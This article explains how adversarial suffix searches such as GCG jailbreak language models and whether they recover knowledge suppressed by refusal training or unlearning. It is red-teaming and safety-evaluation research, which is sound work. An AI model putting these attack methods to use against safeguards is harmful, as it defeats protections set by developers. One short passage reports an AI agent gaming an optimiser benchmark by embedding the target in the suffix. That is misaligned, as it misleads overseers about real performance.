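# Adversarial suffixes and the recovery of suppressed behaviour in language models

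## What it means to suppress a behaviour in a language model

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by computer search, that someone adds to a request to change a language model's response. Developers train language models to decline certain requests, and sometimes train them further to remove particular knowledge. A suffix can often bring the suppressed behaviour back without any change to the model. Researchers disagree about what this proves. Training may have hidden the behaviour without removing it, or the search, which tries a very large number of strings, may have found a suffix that supplies the answer. Developers need to tell these cases apart to know whether dangerous knowledge is gone from a model before release, and this requires some understanding of how the models work.

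### From tokens to replies

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries. For any sequence of tokens the model computes, for every entry in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

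P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The probability a language model assigns to each token depends on all the tokens before it. Attacks through the input are possible because a few added tokens can shift the probability of every token that follows.

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A typical model has billions of them, and once training stops they stay the same for every user. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for one particular input. As Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A stack of layers then adds to that list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A final step converts the result into a score for each vocabulary entry, then converts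 the scores into probabilities. Anything the model has learned must be in the weights, but whether it reaches the output depends on the activations that a given input produces, so a model can learn a fact and never state it in an answer.

After the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, a model only continues documents. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base completes an unfinished sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with loosely related text. Further training on example conversations turns such a model into an assistant. Developers format these conversations with a chat template, in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and who is speaking. The speaker is usually the system, the user or the assistant. System messages contain instructions from whoever deploys the model, and the user does not normally see them.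 The formatted input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the reply is whatever the model predicts next. A chatbot user therefore controls only a middle section of the input, and a suffix they add to a request appears between the request and the closing part of the template.

### Declining and forgetting

Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples) that teaches a model to decline certain requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI traditionally trained ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. They illustrate the weakness of this approach with two prompts that asked OpenAI's model o3 for the same technical figures about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full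 when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user sounded like they meant to do it. Since different phrasing was enough to get the answer, without any search, it is hard to see how the refusal could reflect a lack of knowledge.

OpenAI's alternative, which it built into GPT-5 in August 2025, grades the answer instead of the request. Each training response gets a safety score and a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues found that this improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. The reward trains the model to judge better what to leave out of its answers, but doesn't require it to lose any knowledge.

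Unlearning has the more ambitious aim of removing the knowledge itself. Part of the motive is legal, because data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand the deletion of their personal data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains the safety motive, which is that a model without hazardous knowledge has none to reveal, even if someone uses a jailbreak (an input that defeats refusal training).

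Developers specify what should go and what should stay with two collections of data. The forget set holds the material whose knowledge unlearning should remove, for instance papers on enhanced pandemic pathogens. The retain set holds material whose knowledge the model should keep, such as general biology. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, distinguish three standards of success:

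- Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that developers trained from scratch without the forget set.
- Approximate unlearning reduces the statistical influence of the forget set, without a guarantee that it is all gone.
- Heuristic unlearning produces a model that will not generate the content.

Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so most unlearning work on language models settles for a weaker standard than exact unlearning. The most heuristic methods are nearly the same as refusal training. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists, among the mainstream unlearning methods, one that fine-tunes the model to give a refusal r to a question q about the forget target, by minimising −log P(r | q), which is refusal training on a narrower topic. Another listed method goes further and directly lowers the probability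 of the forget-set text x, by minimising log P(x), but it still constrains only the model's outputs.

Some methods work on activations instead. Li and colleagues train with a loss of the form

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where α sets the balance between the two aims. In RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the best known method of this kind, the forget term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, and the retain term penalises any drift from the original activations on ordinary text. A model could satisfy both terms by scrambling its activations whenever hazardous text appears and leaving the stored facts where they were. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe RMU in much this way, as adding persistent noise once such a context comes up. So the aims of refusal training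 and unlearning differ, but it does not follow that the resulting models do.

### WMDP as a test of what is left

Much of the evidence comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions wanted to avoid publishing anything dangerous. They asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge and left out the most sensitive material, which is why the test is a proxy.

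Successful unlearning should bring the WMDP score close to 25% and leave other abilities intact. The usual test of those other abilities is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. Łucki and colleagues measured both scores on Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. RMU lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9% and its MMLU score from 58.1% to 57.1%. They took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability, even if it would have declined to answer in conversation, so a habit of refusing should not completely hide the knowledge.

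Li and colleagues caution that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because building a weapon also takes the ability to combine many facts in the right order. They argue that a low score suggests the model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. That seems right for a model that never learned the subject, but applying it to an unlearned model means assuming that unlearning removed the knowledge rather than suppressed it, which is the point in dispute.

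### Where an attacker can intervene

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that change only the input text from model tampering, which changes the weights or internal activations. They also count changes to the embeddings as tampering, because the altered embeddings may not correspond to any text a user could type.

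| What the attacker changes | Access required | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | The ability to send messages | Any chatbot user |
| Input embeddings | A copy of the model to run | Anyone holding open or leaked weights |
| Activations | A copy of the model to run | Anyone holding open or leaked weights |
| Weights | A copy of the model, or a service that fine-tunes it on customers' data | Holders of open or leaked weights, and customers of a fine-tuning service |

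White-box access means having a model's weights, and therefore also the gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input or the weights would affect the output. Black-box access means seeing only outputs. A customer of a fine-tuning service falls between the two, able to change the weights without seeing them. Anyone with a chat window can send a suffix, but finding one is much easier with gradients, and GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the search algorithm behind most of these attacks, relies on them. Attackers often run the search on an open model and hope that the suffix also works on a closed one.

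One of the smaller advantages of having the weights is that the attacker can drop the system message. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B to disable refusal, the edited model complied with 22.6% of a set of harmful requests with its default system message and 79.9% without one.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, connects attackers' levels of access to degrees of forgetting. If unlearning only stops the model from producing the material under ordinary prompting, the defence holds against black-box users who prompt it ordinarily, whereas if the knowledge is gone, the defence holds against everyone, including people with the weights. Whether a particular kind of attacker can extract the material is therefore a separate question from whether the model still contains it. RMU's designers had in mind an attacker who sees only the outputs of a model behind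 an interface, so an attack that needs the weights does not show that RMU fails against that attacker, but it can still be good evidence about what the weights contain.

Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones. Che and colleagues point out that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so no one can test them all. The worst behaviour that testers find by trying different inputs is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce.

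### Blocked, rebuilt or supplied

If a model that scored near chance on hazardous biology questions answers many of them correctly after an attack, there are at least three ways to interpret the result.

If the knowledge was **blocked**, it remained intact and training only kept it from reaching the output. Interventions that contain no information about biology should then restore it, such as changing a single pattern in the activations or fine-tuning on unrelated text. The score should return to about its original level, including on questions the attacker never used. The same intervention should do little for a model that never learned the subject.

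A recovered behaviour may have been rebuilt, meaning that training removed part of the knowledge but left enough for the model to relearn the rest quickly. If so, input-level attacks should recover only a part, while fine-tuning should recover much more, with the score rising as the attacker adds examples. Any model can learn biology from enough biology papers, so recovery through fine-tuning is good evidence of remaining knowledge only when it is disproportionately fast, as Łucki and colleagues note. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter check, which is to fine-tune the model on some of the removed facts and then test it on others that nobody could guess from them.

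The attack may have supplied the answers itself. Fine-tuning could do this, since the training examples may contain the answers or hints to them. If so, the gains should depend on how much information the attack could hold, and should shrink on questions unrelated to the ones the attacker used. A model that never knew the subject should also improve about as much as one trained to forget it.

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether an input-level attack can supply knowledge. Łucki and colleagues argue that an attack that leaves the weights unchanged can only reach knowledge the weights still hold. Feng and colleagues reply that the prompt is also a source of information, and that a long string tuned by a search on test questions may encode something about the answers. The argument from unchanged weights is therefore sound only if the prompt adds no relevant information. That assumption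 seems safe for a short string that works on hundreds of unrelated questions, but much less safe for a long string tuned on one question, which might simply force a particular answer. For this reason, Che and colleagues optimised their attacks to work on any prompt.

Comparing the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set would resolve much of the uncertainty, but almost nobody can afford to train a second model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is no true oracle for what a model knows. As a substitute, they use questions about fictitious authors from a benchmark called TOFU. All ten models they tested scored 0% on these questions, which therefore provide a case of near-certain ignorance to compare against, at least for models whose training data does not include the benchmark.

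Researchers in the field tend to think that unlearned information is blocked rather than deleted. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined internal representations and concluded that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress information. *SoK* (2025), a review, reached a similar conclusion about methods that train a model to do badly on the forget set. Feng and colleagues argue that the usual tests cannot support such a firm conclusion and may overstate or understate the success of unlearning.

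### Measuring how much comes back

For refusals, the common measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a grader judges that the attack worked. For unlearned knowledge it is more useful to ask how much of the lost score an attack restores:

recovered share = (score after attack − suppressed score) / (original score − suppressed score)

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 65% on WMDP before unlearning, 30% after it, and 50% under attack. Unlearning removed 35 points and the attack restored 20 of them, so the recovered share is 20/35, or about 57%. A share of 0% means the attack restored nothing, and 100% means it restored the full loss. The share exceeds 100% if the attacked model scores higher than the original. A share of 57% is compatible with more than one explanation of where the answers came from, so a control experiment is needed to distinguish them.

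Papers use other measures that look similar. Deeb and Roger report recovery as a percentage of the accuracy before unlearning, which for the invented model would be 50/65, or 77%. Random guessing would score 38% on this measure. Che and colleagues instead score the unlearning itself relative to chance, and subtract any loss of general ability. Without that subtraction, the invented model's unlearning score would be 87.5%, because it lost 35 of the 40 percentage points that separated it from guessing.

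The recovered share is also unreliable when unlearning had little to remove. A score near 50% on the 1,273 biology questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. That error moves the recovered share by about 4 percentage points when the gap is 35 points, and by about 14 when the gap is 10. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology because unlearning lowered the cybersecurity scores much less and the results there were more volatile.

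## How an adversarial suffix is found

The goal of the search that produced a suffix partly determines whether the suffix could have supplied an answer. Most searches aim to make a chosen piece of text the most likely start of the model's reply.

### The target and the loss

Call the chosen text the target, t, with tokens t₁ to t_H. The suffix s sits between two pieces of fixed text: c₁, which is any system message followed by the request, and c₂, the end of the chat template. The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model continues this input with the target:

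L(s) = −log P(t | c₁, s, c₂) = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | c₁, s, c₂, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a loss of 4.6 means the target has a probability of 1%, a loss of 0.7 means about 50%, and a loss of 0 means certainty. The search looks for the suffix with the lowest loss.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their target was an opening for the model's reply that agrees to the request and restates it. For "Tell me how to bake bread", it would be "Sure, here is how to bake bread". A model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer, and studies of model internals have since examined why.

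They considered two other targets. A complete answer is too specific, because many other suitable answers may be more likely under the model than the attacker's version, and a suffix tuned to one answer would be no use for other requests. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *TAO-Attack* that an attacker usually doesn't know the answer in advance. The first word alone, "Sure", is too loose, because a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely. Repeating the request in the target keeps the reply on the subject.

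This target adds almost nothing to the request, so any correct details the model goes on to give did not come from the target. The same search can also force the model to output a complete string. Zou and colleagues tested this on strings of 3 to 44 tokens and counted only exact matches as successes. An exact match shows control over the output, but it isn't evidence of what the model knew, because the string was chosen beforehand.

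### Why the search is hard

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Gradient descent, the usual way to minimise a loss, takes small steps through a continuous space, but tokens are discrete, so it cannot move from one token to another in small steps. A token's number in the vocabulary is only a label, so tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common.

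Changing one token at a time and always choosing the best change would require running about 640,000 suffixes through the model at each step, because each of the 20 positions has 31,999 alternative tokens. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that an entire GCG attack in its original configuration takes 256,000 evaluations, so one exhaustive step would take more than twice as many evaluations as the whole attack.

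With white-box access, an attacker can estimate the effect of all 640,000 changes at once, with less computation. The method represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, software normally looks up a token's embedding by its number, an operation that has no gradient. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings gives the same result and does have a gradient. The attacker can then treat the vector's entries as if they could vary smoothly and calculate how the loss would change.

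For a token v at position i, the estimate is

predicted change in loss = gᵢ · (e_v − eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the embedding of the current token, e_v is the embedding of the candidate, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the loss continues in a straight line at its current slope. One backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) is enough to calculate it for every token at every position.

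### GCG step by step

GCG uses these estimates to decide which suffixes are worth testing. Starting from a row of placeholder tokens, it repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position.
2. At each position, make a shortlist of the tokens with the largest predicted fall in the loss.
3. Draw a random sample from the shortlists. Each draw gives a suffix that differs from the current one by a single token.
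4. Run the model on every suffix in the sample and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss, and return to step 1.

A toy example shows why step 4 is necessary. Suppose the target is the greeting "hello", the suffix has two positions, and its vocabulary has four tokens: *sun*, *tea*, *map* and *fox*. Each embedding is a single number, respectively 0, 1, 2 and 4. Writing x and y for the embeddings at the two positions, suppose the loss is

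L(x, y) = 0.2 + 0.5(x − 1)² + 0.3(y − 2)²

The search starts from "sun sun", which has a loss of 1.9 and gives the target a probability of 15%. The slope is −1 at position 1 and −1.2 at position 2. There are six possible replacements:

| Replacement | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tea* at position 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| *map* at position 1 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
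| *fox* at position 1 | −4.0 | +4.0 | 5.9 |
| *tea* at position 2 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| *map* at position 2 | −2.4 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| *fox* at position 2 | −4.8 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

If each shortlist holds two tokens, *map* and *fox* qualify at both positions. The gradient ranks *fox* at position 2 first, with a predicted loss of −2.9. That is impossible, because a negative loss would require a probability above 1. The replacement actually leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient is a reliable guide only close to the starting point, and *fox* is the token furthest from it.

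Suppose the random sample contains *fox* at position 1, *fox* at position 2 and *map* at position 2. Their exact losses are 5.9, 1.9 and 0.7, respectively. The search keeps "sun map", which has the lowest loss, and the probability of the target rises to about 50%.

The best suffix is "tea map", with a loss of 0.2 and a probability of 82%. It is now one replacement away, but *tea* is still not on the shortlist for position 1 because the slope there has not changed. Suppose the next sample contains only *map* and *fox* at position 1, with losses of 0.7 and 4.7. GCG chooses *map* because its loss is lower, even though it does not improve on the current suffix. The suffix becomes "map map" and the slope at position 1 becomes +1, which puts *tea* on the shortlist. GCG then finds the best suffix by checking the exact loss for *tea*. A poor shortlist therefore delays the search but does not necessarily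 stop it.

The estimates are also poor in real models. *Faster-GCG* compares the predicted and true rankings of shortlisted tokens over 640 samples and finds a coefficient of 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Penalising tokens far from the current one raises the coefficient to 0.285. Both figures cover only tokens already on the shortlist, so the gradient may still be useful for choosing a few hundred promising tokens out of tens of thousands.

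The gradient can be approximate because the attack makes its final choice among candidates by their exact loss. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip the backward pass and use linear regression to predict the gradient from the model's activations. Their version of GCG still evaluates the candidates' losses. They also tried predicted gradients in a simpler attack that takes one step in embedding space, without checking the exact loss afterwards. On the open model Qwen3-4B, using predicted gradients lowered this attack's success rate from 12.6% to 6.8% but allowed about twelve times as many attempts per second.

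### AutoPrompt and the choice of position

Most of GCG's components predate it. HotFlip, which *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes as a forerunner, simply makes the replacement that has the best gradient estimate. In the toy example, it would choose *fox* at position 2, which brings no improvement.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the shortlist and the exact check. It searches for a few "trigger" tokens that, added to any input, help a model fill in a blank correctly. It works on one trigger position at a time: it shortlists tokens for that position, computes the exact probability of the right answer with each, and keeps the best. GCG instead makes a shortlist for every position and samples from all of them.

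Zou and colleagues gave GCG and AutoPrompt the same number of evaluations. On Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot from 2023, GCG forced 88% of the exact strings and AutoPrompt 25%, a gap they found surprising for such a small change in method. The toy example suggests a reason. If the search had been limited to position 1 from the start, its shortlisted tokens would have given losses of 1.9 and 5.9, and it would have made no progress even though position 2 offered a large improvement.

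AutoPrompt was designed to find out what models know and had nothing to do with refusals. With the right trigger, the model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy without fine-tuning, compared with 85% for a prompt written by hand. On factual questions, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. Shin and colleagues regard such results as a lower bound on what a model knows, because prompting does not add a large set of new parameters.

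This argument resembles the one from unchanged weights and has the same weakness. The search used labelled examples, so the trigger may contain information from them. A few tokens cannot encode the labels of thousands of unseen reviews, but they could indicate the task or make the model favour common answers to a type of factual question.

### One suffix for many requests

The procedure so far produces a suffix for a single request. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests, each with its own target:

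L_total(s) = L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + L_m(s)

The algorithm also adds up the gradients from the requests, after scaling them so that no single request dominates the shortlist. It starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far. In experiments, this worked better than starting with every request at once.

The sum can include losses from more than one model, in the hope that the suffix will transfer to others. The models must share a tokeniser (the software that divides text into tokens) so that their gradients refer to the same vocabulary. Lower loss does not always mean better transfer. In one run on four models, success on other models rose during the first half of the search, then declined as the loss kept falling, which looks like overfitting to those four models.

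A universal suffix can hold little information about the answers it elicits. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 requests and found that it also worked on most of 100 others. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode at most about 300 bits, roughly as much as 37 characters of plain text. That is far too little to contain detailed answers to the 100 other requests, which the search had no access to.

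### What later methods change

Some methods search over mixtures of tokens instead of individual tokens. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) represents each position as a weighted mixture, such as 60% of one token and 40% of another, and adjusts the weights by ordinary gradient descent. After each step, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest valid mixture, in which no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1, and limits how widely they spread over the vocabulary. It then takes the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the exact loss of the resulting string, and keeps the best string found so far.

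Two earlier relaxation methods, GBDA and PEZ, failed to force any exact strings in Zou and colleagues' tests. The 2024 version did much better, succeeding on 87% of requests after 60 seconds per request on Vicuna-7B, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. The measure of success was lenient, based on matching patterns in the reply, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages themselves.

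Converting a mixture back into real tokens still makes the suffix less effective. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a search for suffixes that make small models answer in German, using a loss based on the model's activations instead of a target text. When the 20 positions could hold any embedding, the suffix worked on 97% of 30 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 93% for Qwen3-1.7B, better than the equivalent search over real tokens. A failed suffix search may therefore be due more to the difficulty of searching over tokens than to any resistance in the model. There may also be no 20-token string with the same effect as the best embeddings.

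Other methods search without gradients. They change the current suffix at random, or combine parts of several suffixes as a genetic algorithm does, and keep whatever lowers the loss. They can be used when the attacker can see a model's output probabilities but not its weights. Without gradients to shortlist promising changes, many more of the candidates they try are useless.

A third group keeps the search but changes its goal, because a low token-forcing loss does not guarantee an answer. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example from Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a suffix that gave the affirmative opening a probability above 60%, and the model then completed the reply harmlessly. They propose maximising the expected score of the model's whole response:

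maximise over s: E[R(y)], with y drawn from P(y | c₁, s, c₂)

R(y) is a judge's score for response y. At each step the algorithm collects up to four responses, including the model's most likely one and a random one. It compares each response's score with the average of the others, and favours suffixes that make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Token forcing is the special case that considers only one response, the fixed target.

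The new objective roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B. Geisler and colleagues suggest that a different score could be used to test unlearning. A successful recovery would then be harder to interpret, because a judge that rewards correct answers gives the search information about those answers.

In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) keep the affirmative target but split the search into two stages. They tracked the loss at several positions in the target during GCG runs and concluded that the first token was the main obstacle. The first stage therefore looks for a suffix that produces a word such as "Sure" for any request, and the second uses this suffix as the starting point for a search on the full target. The second stage deals with the joke problem, because the full target repeats the request.

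TAO-Attack, the method of Xu and colleagues, changes both the loss and the choice of tokens. Its loss has two stages. During the first, the search tries to make the affirmative opening t likely and a refusal r after it unlikely:

L₁(s) = −log P(t | c₁, s, c₂) + α · log P(r | c₁, s, c₂, t)

where α sets the weight of the second term. The refusals are ones the model itself gave when the same request came with random suffixes. Once the reply begins with the target, the loss penalises whatever the model wrote next, on the assumption that this continuation was a harmless imitation of an answer. If refusals reappear for several steps in a row, the search returns to the first stage.

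TAO-Attack changes how tokens are chosen to address a flaw in GCG's ranking. The product gᵢ · (e_v − eᵢ) can be large because the candidate lies in the right direction or because it is far away, and estimates for distant tokens are the least reliable. TAO-Attack first selects the candidates whose direction best matches the direction in which the loss falls fastest. It then takes distance into account by favouring those with the larger predicted improvement.

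Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately. A GCG baseline succeeded on 55% of requests, and the new token choice raised this to 65%. Adding the first-stage loss raised it to 100% and cut the average number of steps from 620 to 261. The second stage saved only another 18 steps. The loss therefore appears to matter more than the token choice, but the two versions without it also used a different target template, which required the model to describe its own answer as harmful. Some of the improvement may come from dropping that template.

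The last family of methods uses the results of earlier searches. A GCG run tests many suffixes and reports only one, although many others may work. AmpleGCG, as described in *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), collects these other suffixes, keeps those that a scoring model judges successful, and trains a language model to produce a suffix for a given request. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) train a small generator that does not take the request as input, using 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found for three open models. The generator learns to compress each suffix to a set of numbers and rebuild it, so it can then turn random numbers into new suffixes. Generation takes 0.04 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.46 seconds for the best earlier generator.

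Rajput and Subramanyam use a bound to explain why this should work. The average success rate of the generated suffixes differs from that of the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The bound is correct but has little practical use. If only a tenth of the generated suffixes are exact copies from the training set, the distance is at least 0.9, and the bound allows almost any success rate. The evidence that the generator has learned something general comes from the tests on new requests.

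Those tests do help determine whether a suffix supplies the answer itself. The generator never receives the request, and none of the test requests was used to produce its training suffixes, so the suffixes it generates cannot have been tailored to the answers.

### Optimisers designed by AI agents

By 2026 several dozen of these methods existed, but their published results were hard to compare because the papers used different targets, judges and amounts of computing. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve on the methods. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had access to code and results for 33 existing methods. It repeatedly wrote a new optimiser, tested it with a fixed amount of computing and used the result to plan the next version.

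In one benchmark, the target was a sequence of ten random tokens and the input was a 15-token suffix with no request. A random sequence has no meaning to exploit, so success depends only on how well the method optimises. The agent ran 100 experiments, first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For comparison, Optuna, an automated tuning program, adjusted the settings of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials for each.

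The agent's sixth version already beat the best result from Optuna, and version 82 reached a loss about ten times lower. On new random targets, the average losses over five models were as follows:

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The agent's version 82 | 1.85 |
| I-GCG (GCG with rescaled internal gradients), tuned by Optuna | 2.51 |
| TAO-Attack, token choice only | 3.26 |
| GCG | 4.43 |
| Projected gradient descent | 4.44 |
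| AutoPrompt | 9.24 |
| Faster-GCG | 10.8 |
| Best-of-N (random changes, no gradients) | 15.7 |
| GCG with the REINFORCE objective | 16.0 |

These losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, a loss of 1.85 corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% for each token, and 4.43 to about 1%.

A good attack can still score poorly in *Claudini*. The paper removes components designed for jailbreaking, such as harmfulness judges, and the REINFORCE objective gets little useful signal when its score only counts matching random tokens. Faster-GCG's poor result is harder to explain, because it had no such components to remove and its designers report that it needs an eighth of GCG's evaluations. Its settings may suit affirmative targets and ordinary requests better than random ones.

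On Llama-2-7B, Version 82 had a loss of 4.49, worse than the 3.05 of GCG tuned by Optuna. The agent also had an advantage in the comparison, because it worked on three models while Optuna tuned only on Qwen. But on Qwen, Version 82's loss was much lower than that of the best tuned method, 0.27 against 2.24.

*Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm, and most of the progress came from recombining parts of known methods. Version 82 builds on ADC, a relaxation method that gradually moves from mixtures of tokens to single tokens, and adds the gradient rescaling used in I-GCG. The agent reached this version after trying dozens of variants that changed only the settings. Its more original ideas were ways to continue when the search got stuck, such as randomly replacing some tokens after a long period without improvement.

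Agents reached a much lower loss when they started with the full library of earlier methods. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss during development was 0.12 with the library and 2.12 with only GCG and internet access. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. *Claudini* suggests that the set-up may have limited the agents' originality, because they could only test complete attacks and had little chance to explore half-formed ideas.

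No model has learned a random sequence in advance, so in every success on this benchmark the prompt supplies the output. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 worked out that a ten-token target fits in a 15-token suffix, and it began the search with the target already there. The loss on new targets fell to 0.04, lower than any genuine optimiser achieved on the same model, because the attacked model only had to copy the target from the suffix.

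## Mathematical results on what inputs can elicit

A successful search proves that one string works on one model. Several groups have tried to prove more generally that a suitable input exists for every behaviour a model could show, or even for every possible output. Their results rest on very different assumptions about the model, which largely determine how relevant each result is to suppressed knowledge.

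### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start with a function B that scores any sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one behaviour, such as politeness. The behaviour of a model P after a prompt s is the average score of the next sentence it produces:

B_P(s) = E[B(x)], with x drawn from P(x | s)

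A well-aligned model has an average close to +1 when nobody is attacking it. For a negative number γ, Wolf and colleagues call a model γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every positive ε, some prompt brings the average below γ + ε.

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, treats the model as a mixture of two components:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

A language model can be described as a mixture of a distribution P₋ over badly behaved text and a distribution P₊ over well-behaved text, where α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The idea is that training data comes from rude authors as well as polite ones, and the model gives both kinds some probability at the start of a document. Alignment training lowers α. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls this kind of training support-preserving, because it makes harmful outputs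 rarer but doesn't make any output impossible that was possible before.

The theorem needs two conditions. P₋ must have an average score of γ or lower after every prompt, and the two components must remain distinguishable. To check the latter, imagine sampling a text from P₋ one sentence at a time. On average, each new sentence must be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a margin of at least β:

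E[log (P₋(next sentence | text so far) / P₊(next sentence | text so far))] > β

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If both conditions hold and α is above zero, a prompt exists that brings the average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The length of the attack depends on the logarithm of 1/α, so training that makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences.

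### The attack as an update of odds

The core of the proof is Bayes' rule. Under the mixture, the probability of the prompt s followed by a sentence x is

P(s, x) = α · P₋(s) · P₋(x | s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s) · P₊(x | s)

Dividing by P(s) gives the probability of x after the prompt. The result is still a mixture of the two components, but their weights are now proportional to α · P₋(s) and (1 − α) · P₊(s). The ratio of these weights gives the odds in favour of the bad component:

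new odds = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt therefore works if it is much more typical of badly behaved text than of well-behaved text. Suppose the prior odds are one to a million and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under P₋ as under P₊:

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of bad to good | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
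| 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Eight sentences are enough to make the bad component dominate. The theorem gives an upper bound of 8.3, which rounds up to nine sentences (with β = log 10 ≈ 2.3 and ε = 0.02). Most of the change happens between the fifth and seventh sentences, so a tester who stopped at four would have little warning.

The same calculation applies to some defences. If the developer generates n replies and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the attack needs (log n)/β more sentences, or two more in this example when n = 100. A system message that sets a good tone lowers the starting odds, so the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to the message's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to outweigh those too.

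### Testing the assumptions

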